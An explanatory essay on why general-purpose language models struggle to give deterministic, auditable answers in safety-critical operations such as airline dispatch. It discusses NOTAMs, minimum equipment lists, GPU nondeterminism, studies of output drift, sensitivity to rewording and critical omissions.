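# Why general-purpose language models struggle to give deterministic, auditable answers in safety-critical operations

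## What operational decision support requires and how a language model answers

Operational decision support is software that informs or recommends decisions during live operations, while a person remains responsible for them. An airline dispatcher uses it to check whether a flight may depart, and a maintenance controller to check whether an aircraft may fly with a broken part. Air traffic controllers use it to sequence arriving aircraft. In a nuclear plant's control room, it can help a shift supervisor find which operating limits apply while a pump is out of service. Because much of what these people have to read is prose, operators have become interested in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual objection is that a general-purpose language model, trained on broad text to continue or answer any prompt, is neither deterministic nor auditable.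 Roughly, this means that it may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and that nobody may be able to establish afterwards why it answered as it did.

Proposals for such use already exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that use tools, describes one system that treats the landing order of arriving aircraft as a language task, and another that proposes flight plans around hazardous winds. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, reports that the industry is exploring uses of AI that include assisting pilots and controllers, supporting flight operations and predictive maintenance.

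*Responsibility for operational control* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing a US airline flight. Both must sign the release, and they may do so only if both believe that the flight can be made safely. According to *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the same regulations, the dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. Decision support therefore only gives advice, whereas automatic control, such as an autopilot or the system that shuts down a reactor, acts on its own readings without waiting for a person. EASA likewise separates AI that assists people from AI that acts.

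Errors also matter less when the same models are used for office work. A clumsy email does little harm, its reader can see that it is clumsy, and many versions of it would be acceptable. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a test of what language models know about aviation operations, restricts its proposals to business work that is not safety-critical. That distinction is between tasks, however, and the same model may be used for both kinds in one afternoon. Summarising tonight's notices for a crew resembles office work, but the summary could omit a notice that the crew needs to operate safely.

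### A dispatch case

One departure is small enough to follow from start to finish. It depends on two kinds of document that people outside aviation rarely meet.

A NOTAM, or notice to airmen, is a short coded notice to pilots and dispatchers about a temporary change, such as a shortened runway. It gives the abnormal status of a facility and leaves the normal one unsaid, in a language of special contractions, as the FAA's *What is a NOTAM?* explains. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

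A minimum equipment list is the approved list of items that may be out of order at departure and the conditions that then apply. An aircraft is certified on the assumption that everything installed works, and the list allows temporary exceptions. Postponing a repair under the list is called deferral. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives three standard repair deadlines of 3, 10 and 120 days, and a further category in which the deadline is set for each item. A deferred item may also increase fuel use or reduce the flight's permitted altitude, weight or performance, and the dispatcher has to plan for these effects.

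Now take an invented case, with numbers chosen purely for illustration:

- The runway offers 2,800 m.
- A NOTAM withdraws 400 m of it from 22:00 to 04:00 UTC, the time standard that aviation uses everywhere.
- The aircraft needs 2,300 m to take off.
- An item deferred under the minimum equipment list adds 150 m to that.
- Departure is at 22:30 UTC.

The departure falls within the hours of the NOTAM, so 2,400 m of runway remain. The aircraft needs 2,450 m. The runway is 50 m too short, so the aircraft is not permitted to depart.

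| Conditions the dispatcher takes into account | Needed | Available | May it depart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTAM and deferred item | 2,450 m | 2,400 m | No |
| Deferred item only | 2,450 m | 2,800 m | Yes |
| NOTAM only | 2,300 m | 2,400 m | Yes |
| Neither | 2,300 m | 2,800 m | Yes |

A dispatcher gets a no only after finding both conditions. Finding one or neither gives a yes, which doesn't look suspicious because there seem to be at least 100 m to spare. A correct answer can also become wrong when the schedule changes. Yes would be correct for a departure at 21:50, but not if the last bags then arrive twenty minutes late.

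The invented case reduces the take-off calculation to a single number, but real rules are more involved. *Airplanes*, the US rule in the eCFR on take-off limits for turbine-powered aircraft, requires three comparisons, each with a different definition of the distance needed. One uses the accelerate-stop distance, which is the distance an aircraft needs to speed up, abandon the take-off and brake to a halt. All three need correction for wind, temperature, altitude and runway slope. The FAA also warns that deferred items can affect one another, so adding up their penalties separately may not be enough.

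In September 2023, two crews at Melbourne Airport took off within eleven days of each other using calculations for the full length of a runway that had been shortened. *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025), by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reports that nightly resurfacing work had shortened the runway by 1,568 m, leaving 2,239 m for an accelerate-stop. The crews of a Malaysia Airlines Airbus and a Bamboo Airways Boeing both had the NOTAM in their briefing packages but overlooked what it meant for them. Their calculations gave accelerate-stop distances of 3,463 m for the Airbus and 3,500 m for the Boeing. Both aircraft left the ground beyond the temporary end of the runway and crossed the edge of the works, where people were working, at heights of about 7 m and 4.5 m. Both could have taken off within the limit. With the shortened runway selected, the same software would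 have prescribed full thrust and accelerate-stop distances of 2,047 m and 2,205 m.

Unlike the crews, the dispatchers had used the shorter runway in their calculations, but they did not draw attention to it because it did not restrict the flight. The Bamboo Airways dispatcher even emailed the crew that there were no special NOTAMs. People now ask language models to write short briefings like this, which can sound confident even when a notice is missing.

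### How conventional software reaches the answer

Conventional software works on structured data, meaning values in named fields such as runway length, start time, end time and penalty. For the invented case, a programmer writes the rule once. The program takes the published runway length and subtracts whatever any NOTAM withdraws at the time of departure. It then takes the distance the aircraft needs and adds the penalty for every deferred item. If the aircraft needs more runway than is available, the answer is no. A program that applies explicitly written rules to structured data is called a rules engine. Given the same data, it returns the same result every time, and an auditor can read the line of code that produced it.

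The line of code may still be wrong. A careless programmer might check whether the departure time is later than 22:00 and earlier than 04:00. On the clock, 22:30 is not earlier than 04:00, so the program would not apply the NOTAM and would allow the flight. The same error would occur every night, which would at least make it easy to reproduce, until someone tested a departure before midnight and corrected the comparison.

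A harder problem is that a person or a system must turn the notice into the right input before the rule runs. In Melbourne, the performance software had one menu entry for the full runway and another for the runway under works. The crews chose the full runway, and the software calculated correctly for a runway length that was not available that night.

*Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows why programmers struggle to automate that step. Airports and authorities issue more than a million NOTAMs a year, and terms and format vary by region. The 12,347 that the researchers collected averaged about 45 words, and the longest ran to 1,541. Fixed rules and templates handle this variety badly, and they do even worse with information that a notice leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a dispatcher understands "RWY 09L degraded 300M" to refer to the approach lights of runway 09L, but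 a program that looked for a runway name next to a distance might well subtract 300 m from the runway's length. Experts seldom disagree about what a notice means, however. Two dispatchers who labelled the notices independently reached an agreement score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

Better data would remove some of this work. The FAA's new NOTAM service is supposed to supply digital data that other companies can turn into graphics or plain language, according to the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*. But Brooker and Hughes expect the wider move to modern formats to take decades, and they note that maintenance records still exist as scanned paper with stamps and ink signatures. A program that can read all these formats is therefore appealing.

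### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model receives the dispatcher's question as text, called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and a neural network performs a long series of calculations on these lists.

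The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Later stages adjust them further so that the model follows instructions and answers questions. In ordinary use, the weights no longer change. No single weight holds the rule about runway length, and the weights can't contain a NOTAM issued this evening. That notice has to be in the context, which is the text the model can draw on while it answers: the prompt, any attached documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Including the notice in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, just as including the NOTAM in the Melbourne briefing packages didn't guarantee that the crews would.

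The calculation ends in a score for every token the model knows, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, then

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T).

Software picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

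Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that at a temperature of 1 "No" has a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 60% and 40%. At 0.5, they become about 84% and 16%. At zero the formula no longer works, and by convention the software always takes the most probable token, here "No". But if the NOTAM has had too little influence on the scores and "Yes" is the token with 70%, the model will wrongly answer "Yes" every time at a temperature of zero, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would answer correctly 30% of the time.

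Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, because of how providers run the models. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests, and some values return an error.

Current models usually generate some working before they answer yes or no. In it, a model can write out 2,800 − 400 and 2,300 + 150 and compare the results, which is easy arithmetic for current models. They can also call tools by generating text that another program reads as a request, for instance to look up a runway or run a performance calculation. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats such connections to flight databases, weather feeds and routing software as necessary for operational assistants. A rules engine called this way still returns the same output for the same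 input, but the values it receives come from tokens the model generates. If the model passes on 2,800 m as the available length, the same mistake the Melbourne crews made with a menu, the engine will calculate correctly and return a wrong yes.

Fluent wording makes mistakes harder to notice. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models as air traffic controllers in exchanges of several turns. Adding a worked transcript to the prompt brought the wording of eight models closer to a human controller's, but a separate judge did not score their answers any higher. The best match with the human's wording was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure alone is weak evidence against the models, since two competent controllers may phrase an instruction differently. The unchanged judge scores are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the transcript changed how the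 models phrased their answers but not their decisions. The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine transmissions, support training simulators or screen recordings.

### What "deterministic and auditable" asks for

The phrase sounds like two properties. In the dispatch case it breaks up into at least six demands:

1. **The same answer each time.** Determinism, strictly, means that identical input to an identical system always gives identical output. A dispatcher also needs consistency: "Can it go at 22:30?" and "Is a 22:30 departure allowed?" should get answers with the same meaning.
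2. **No critical omission.** The NOTAM and the deferred item must both enter the answer.
3. **A source for each statement.** The 400 m should lead back to the NOTAM now in force, and the 150 m to the current edition of the minimum equipment list.
4. **A reason.** The dispatcher should learn that the flight is 50 m short, and this should be what actually produced the no.
5. **A record.** An outsider should be able to reconstruct the decision later from the inputs, versions, sources, steps and outputs that the operator has kept.
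6. **Evidence before approval.** Before the system advises on a real flight, somebody has to show that it does its job safely within declared limits.

A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The pilots in Melbourne each made the performance calculation independently and then compared results, which is a sound way to catch slips. The figures agreed because both pilots had selected the full runway. Repeating a calculation helps catch random errors, but not an omission that everyone shares. Conversely, a model that answers no in different words on every run is not strictly deterministic, even though it gives the dispatcher the right decision each time. The varied wording makes auditing harder, because a simple comparison of the old text with the new will report a mismatch.

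Links to sources also don't reveal what an answer leaves out. An answer might link the 2,300 m to the correct page of the flight manual and the 150 m to the correct line of the equipment list, and still miss the NOTAM, because links support only the statements the answer makes.

"Traceability" can mean that a user can find the source of a recommendation, or that each requirement on a program is linked to the code that implements it and the test that verifies it. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, uses the second meaning. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) argues that language models violate DO-178C, among other rules, because they give no provenance for what they recommend, so a safety engineer cannot validate the source. That complaint about sources is fair for a model working from its weights alone, but a program could meet DO-178C's traceability requirements without showing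 a dispatcher which NOTAM it used.

A log can accurately preserve a model's explanation even if that explanation is false. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output, so a convincing paragraph about runway length need not describe the calculation that produced the answer. A missing record also cannot be replaced later. Both Melbourne flights continued to their destinations, so their cockpit voice recordings were overwritten. The ATSB had flight data, radio recordings and camera footage to show what the aircraft did, but it relied largely on the pilots' recollections for what they had noticed in their briefings.

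Evidence for approval has to cover future flights, and a log of past answers cannot do that by itself. A tester can read the rules engine's code to find where its answer changes (at 22:00, at 04:00, and when the distance needed exceeds the distance available) and try a case on either side of each threshold. A language model has no such list of thresholds to read. Its answer might change at 22:00, as it should, but it might also change because someone worded the same NOTAM differently.

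## Determinism: whether the same question gets the same answer

An operator who asks for the same answer each time could mean any of four things. The strictest is bit-identical output, where a dispatcher who sends the same prompt again gets the same reply, character for character. A looser requirement is the same decision, where the wording may change but the answer can't switch from no to yes. Consistency means getting the same decision even when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Correctness means that the decision fits the facts, so if an aircraft needs 2,450 m of runway and has 2,400 m, the answer has to be no.

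A program that always replies "Yes, the flight may depart," whatever the dispatcher types, would be deterministic, and rewording the question would never change its decision. It would also be wrong about the 22:30 departure every night. The table compares it with three other invented systems.

| What the system replies in the dispatch case | Identical text? | Same decision on every run? | Same decision when reworded? | Correct? |
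|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always "No", with an explanation that varies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed reply to each prompt, but "No" to one wording and "Yes" to another | Yes | Yes | No | For one wording |
| Usually "No", now and then "Yes" | No | No | No | Usually |

A system that was always correct would also reach the same decision on every run and under every rewording, though its text might vary. But a system can reach the same decision every time and still be wrong. To detect the flaw in the program in the first row, a tester needs cases where the right answer changes, such as the same flight with the NOTAM cancelled.

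*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines determinism for a fixed model, with everything about the installation that affects its arithmetic also held fixed. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for any random choices must produce the same scores, bit for bit, and the same tokens at every position that both reach. The definition doesn't require the tokens to be right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy it while computing something other than what its designers intended.

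### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of token, but the model's scores for the tokens may still differ slightly between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces these differences to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and a power that sets the number's scale. Adding a small number to a large one can therefore lose the small one. For example, 0.1 + 1e20 − 1e20, where 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros, equals 0.1 in exact arithmetic, regardless of the order of operations. If the computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 first, the exact result has more digits than the format can hold, so the 0.1 is lost in rounding and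 subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 0, then adds 0.1 to get 0.1.

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

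A language model computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate in parallel, and a small program called a kernel divides each operation among the cores. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the kernel divides the work. A large batch contains enough separate sums for every core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, assigning whole sums to cores would leave some idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and add their partial totals. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right gets 1,230. If a second core adds the two fours and the first then adds that total, the result is 1,240.

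The number of other people using the server can therefore change the scores in the dispatcher's reply, but only by changing the order of addition. No content leaks from one customer to another. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for running models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism.

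In the kernels that language models use to generate text, the order in which GPU cores finish does not affect the sums. Many engineers had blamed varying answers on that unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies, but a dispatcher controls only one of those requests and cannot record the others.

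Batch size is the main cause of differing answers. The way a server groups the sums can also change depending on whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. The conference paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports experiments in which responses differed significantly when the number or version of the GPUs changed.

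Most of these differences are too small to matter. If "No" leads "Yes" by a wide margin, a change in the last digit of the scores leaves "No" in front. The outcome can flip only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a reply contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for those that follow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a flip. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, first one at a time and then at six per second, so that the server batched them. Of the 80 replies they plot, each 512 tokens long, most matched the first run for hundreds of tokens, and some matched it to the end. But once one token differed, the remaining text usually diverged almost at once.

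When a model writes out its working before it answers, an early difference in wording between runs can do more damage because it can affect all the working that follows. Suppose one run begins with "The NOTAM applies from 22:00" and another with "The published length is 2,800 m". Both sentences are true, and the second run may still get to the NOTAM a few lines later, but it may instead compare 2,800 m with 2,450 m without considering the NOTAM.

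### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both were correct. The experiment did not measure how many of the 80 versions differed in a fact.

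Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, come closer to counting changed decisions. They ran two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, each with a single right answer, and changed only the server load, from 8 problems at once to 64 to all 1,319. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on 33 problems for Qwen (2.5% of the total) and 16 for Llama (1.2%), so most of the variation was in wording. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads because some answers became wrong as others became right. A report that gave only average accuracy would therefore show almost no change.

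*Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much newer model, GPT-6, which filled in a 24-item personality questionnaire for Tokyo 18 times. Between runs with the same reasoning setting, 85.4% of the individual item scores matched exactly. The scores produced the same overall personality type in all 18 runs.

These results, like those for commercial services, come from very different kinds of tests and can't be read as a single rate of drift. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts, ranging from the capital of France to a haiku about the ocean, to two of Anthropic's models, ten times each at a temperature of zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a temperature of zero did not make this service deterministic. These rates are little evidence of how often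 a decision would change, because the comparison treats any changed character as a mismatch, whether it comes from a new last line in a haiku or a different answer to a sum. With so few prompts, a handful of them can also change the rate substantially.

The most often quoted figures come from finance. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models at IBM on three tasks: answering questions from banks' annual filings, summarising client information in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran every combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. At a temperature of zero, the shares of identical replies were as follows.

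| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models drift more and that regulated firms should prefer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size). Their data do not support the first conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model of its size in the test, so its design, the way its host runs it, or some other difference could equally explain the result. Hosting also varied, with Qwen2.5-7B running on a local machine and the others in IBM's cloud. Llama-3.3-70B, roughly nine times the size of the small models, matched them on two of the three tasks. Khatchadourian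 and Franco also write at one point that architecture matters more than scale.

Thinking Machines Lab provides a counterexample. It ran a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, on kernels designed to give repeatable output, and the model returned the same text all 1,000 times.

The samples are also small, so the rates are imprecise. Two identical replies out of 16 make 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. On database queries, GPT-OSS-120B even scored higher with some randomness (31.3%) than with none. A perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of only 81%, so it would be a poor basis for calling a model ready for audit. The study does suggest that consistency depends on the task, and a database query offers fewer ways to say the same thing than a paragraph does. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B's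 queries and summaries stayed identical, while its answers about filings fell to 56.3%.

### What deterministic serving costs

The remedy is to make kernels batch-invariant, so that they add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the three kinds of operation in which the order could change, and published the code. With the replacements, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The lab had not put much effort into optimising the deterministic versions.

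SGLang and vLLM, two programs that many organisations use to run models on their own hardware, soon offered deterministic modes based on the same idea. In SGLang's mode, one dispatcher's request for a deterministic reply would slow down everyone else on the server. Gond and colleagues found this effect on a server that produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests in progress and 931 with eleven. If the eleventh needed a deterministic reply, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415.

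Several groups reduced how much determinism slows a server during 2026. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed and then recompute it in chunks of a fixed size. Where the two versions differ, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests never need a correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and controls the size of the batches they receive, adding padding when there are too few real requests. It reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

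Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while existing deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures for the existing modes come from overloaded servers with growing queues. In the two cases the researchers repeated at loads each system could sustain, the existing modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as the new system.

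Even the older modes might be fast enough for an airline. A dispatcher loses very little by waiting twelve seconds instead of six for a check on a flight, and a dispatch office sends far fewer requests than a public chatbot receives.

It is less certain that the deterministic mode always gives the same results. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two sets of kernels, by changing the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and the use of stored calculations. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches under every kind of change. One of the vLLM combinations matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed and in none of 90 when the division of the prompt changed. These mismatches were in the scores and don't necessarily change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't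 regard them all as faults. Still, an operator would have to test the mode on its own model and hardware before relying on it. Qin and colleagues' own system has a computer-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than ordinary serving.

All of these results depend on controlling the server, and an airline that rents a model over the internet cannot choose the kernels or the batches. Anthropic's warning about temperature zero applies to other providers too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosted services currently give no guarantee of determinism. An airline that requires bit-identical output therefore has to run a model with published weights on machines it controls, or negotiate special terms with a provider. The first option rules out models that companies offer only through their own servers, which may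 be the ones that interpret the notices most accurately.

### Rewordings and close variants

Dispatchers rarely send the same prompt twice. They ask about the same runway an hour later, or about the same deferred item on another aircraft, and their wording varies. A test of strict determinism repeats an identical prompt, so it doesn't cover these questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that comes closer. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about symbols. The prompts are grouped into 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to a news report, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers gave 18 models two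 scores. The first was the share of prompts a model answered correctly on a single try. The second gave credit for a family only when the model succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and across the variations.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, so they failed at least once in about one family in seven. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so these failures did not come from a lack of ability.

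Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. That makes the result more relevant to operations, because a dispatcher on a night shift also needs a series of right answers, and an airline that saw only the 97% figure would overestimate how reliably the model can provide them.

The exam's results apply only partly to the dispatch case. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam over-represents questions that models get wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a weakness that matters for a model reading scanned maintenance records with stamps and signatures but not for one reading a NOTAM as text. Finally, objects and layout change along with the wording, so the results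 can't show how much rewording alone would matter.

Evidence on wording alone is older or less directly relevant. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two legitimate courses of action, varying the topic and the role the model was to play. For 11 of the models, they also tried a Russian translation and a second temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale depending on the framing, although the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. A model has little reason to stick to one option when neither is wrong, so answers may well be more stable when a question has a definite answer. The same paper reviews earlier tests that did have right answers. In one, 100 templates for the same exam questions produced a gap of about 10% between the best and worst template in a typical subject. In another, GPT-4 chose the option in one particular position up to 92% of the time.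 GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better, so the sizes of these effects probably no longer apply.

Evidence in the review also suggests that testers learn more from varying a prompt than from repeating it. In one statistical analysis it cites, going from 1 to 20 repetitions of each prompt raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. In another comparison, at equal cost, changing the order of the options brought a model's judgements closer to people's than asking again in the same order did. A tester with 1,000 runs available for the dispatch case would learn more from 200 phrasings, with the NOTAM present and absent, than from running the same prompt 1,000 times.

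An airline could avoid some rewordings by replacing the free-text question with a form, so that every dispatcher's request for a departure check reaches the model in the same words. It can't standardize the notices, which come from outside the airline and take up many more lines of the prompt. A model that correctly accounts for a shortened runway in one country's phrasing might miss it in another's.

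### Nondeterminism as an engineering choice

The variation comes from the way servers schedule arithmetic, and providers accept it because this scheduling makes their servers faster. One can therefore reasonably argue that nondeterminism is an engineering choice and gives no reason in principle to keep language models out of operations. Thinking Machines Lab takes this view and calls the habit of dismissing small numerical differences defeatism.

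The argument is right about bit-identical output. The 1,000 identical replies show that a large model can produce it, and the 2026 work shows that this is possible without much overhead. Determinism doesn't require a temperature of zero either. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and it can repeat them if it keeps the seed. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at a temperature of 1 on each of three models, then reproduced every reply bit for bit under different batches.

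However, Xin and colleagues state that outputs are guaranteed to match only within one installation, with one model and one set of fixed choices. A new version of the model ends the guarantee, and a change of GPU may end it too. To reproduce an answer from a model that calls tools, such as a weather service, the operator also needs the tools' original replies.

The guarantee also applies only to identical input. If the software adds the current time to each prompt, or lists the NOTAMs in order of arrival, two requests about the same flight a minute apart are different inputs. Even a deterministic system may answer no to the first and yes to the second, and it will repeat both answers whenever someone replays the pair. Batch-invariant kernels also don't give a language model the readable thresholds of a rules engine.

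Determinism can hide how close a model is to giving a different answer. Suppose the notice is ambiguous and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. At a temperature of zero on a deterministic server, twenty runs produce twenty yeses, so the answer looks certain. At a temperature of 1, about nine of the twenty would be noes, and the tester would know that the case is close. Some researchers argue for repeated sampling because a single fixed answer can conceal failures that a model produces only rarely. A tester can try many seeds to see how the answers vary, and the operator can fix one seed for daily use so that every reply is repeatable.

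Determinism mostly helps an operator do better engineering. If the airline changes one sentence of its instructions to the model and reruns 5,000 old cases, every difference in the results comes from that sentence. Without determinism, some differences would be noise, and someone would have to sort them out by hand. Determinism also makes faults easier to find. Khatchadourian and Franco mention an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which a software error made Claude produce odd output only at particular batch sizes. An engineer who can't reproduce the batch may never see such an error again.

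The same applies to a wrong yes in the dispatch case. If it occurs as rarely as "New York City" did in the Feynman test, 8 times in 1,000, an engineer would need 125 attempts on average to see it once. A deterministic server reproduces it on the first attempt. The engineer can then remove or reword the notices one at a time and see when the answer changes. This identifies the inputs that the error depends on but doesn't correct it.

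A deterministic server also makes one common safeguard useless. For high-stakes decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco recommend running the model several times and proceeding only if the outputs agree. They also recommend a temperature of zero and fixed seeds. When the model's outputs vary, comparing runs is an easy way to spot doubtful cases. But if the temperature and seed settings work perfectly, every run gives the same answer, and a wrong yes passes the agreement check each time. The Melbourne pilots' cross-checks failed for the same reason. To catch such an error, the second calculation has to differ from the first in its inputs or its method.

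## Recall and reliability: why broad knowledge does not prevent critical omissions

An answer can lead a dispatcher to the wrong decision even if every fact in it is true. Suppose ten facts bear on the 22:30 departure: the runway's published length, the 400 m that the NOTAM withdraws, the distance the aircraft needs, the penalty for the deferred item, the departure time, the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature, the airport's altitude and the runway's slope. A model states nine of them correctly, leaves out the NOTAM and concludes that the aircraft may depart.

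Recall is the share of the relevant facts that an answer contains, here 90%. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct and relevant, which is 100% for the nine facts. If the model had instead left out the slope of a level runway, both scores would have been the same, but its conclusion would have been right.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one measure, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An answer that gives the nine facts but omits the NOTAM scores 0.95 out of 1.

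Higher recall usually lowers precision. A model that copied every notice into its answer would omit nothing, but the dispatcher would still have to read them all. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off while building *Knots*, their collection of NOTAMs. An expert marked important information in 500 notices that did not fit the standard data fields, such as a mention of snow. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, then searched for it in several passes. The first passes found 96% of the marked items with a precision of 84%. A further round, in which the model criticised and merged its own proposals, raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 93%, so it missed 7% of the important items instead of 4%. The F1 score still rose from 89% to 92%. The second version is a sensible choice for designing data fields, which was the purpose of the study, but a dispatcher might well prefer the first because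 it omits less.

### What training and average scores reward

The first stage of training normally gives every token equal weight, so predicting "400" in a sentence about a shortened runway counts no more than predicting "the". In later stages, people or other models usually rate whole answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. A rater can easily see that an answer is clear and covers many points, but has to read the notices to discover that the answer omits one. Training for helpful, fluent answers therefore probably rewards coverage and plausibility more reliably than it rewards including the fact that determines the correct decision.

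Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the actions and details from air traffic control instructions. One version was trained with every token counting equally, and the other with more weight on the tokens for altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns (the names that identify aircraft on the radio). The equal-weight version got 39.6% of the instructions completely right, and the weighted version got 58.4%. The weighted version also went through its training examples three times instead of twice, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

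Average scores can also hide critical omissions. If an airline makes 1,000 departure checks and ten should end in a no because of a shortened runway, a program that always answers yes is right 99% of the time. A model that catches five of the ten and makes no other mistakes is right 99.5% of the time. Another model catches all ten but wrongly stops twenty flights, so it is right 98% of the time. Its accuracy is lower than that of the program that never stops a flight, even though its mistakes only cause delays, while the program's could destroy an aircraft.

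### What models know about aviation operations

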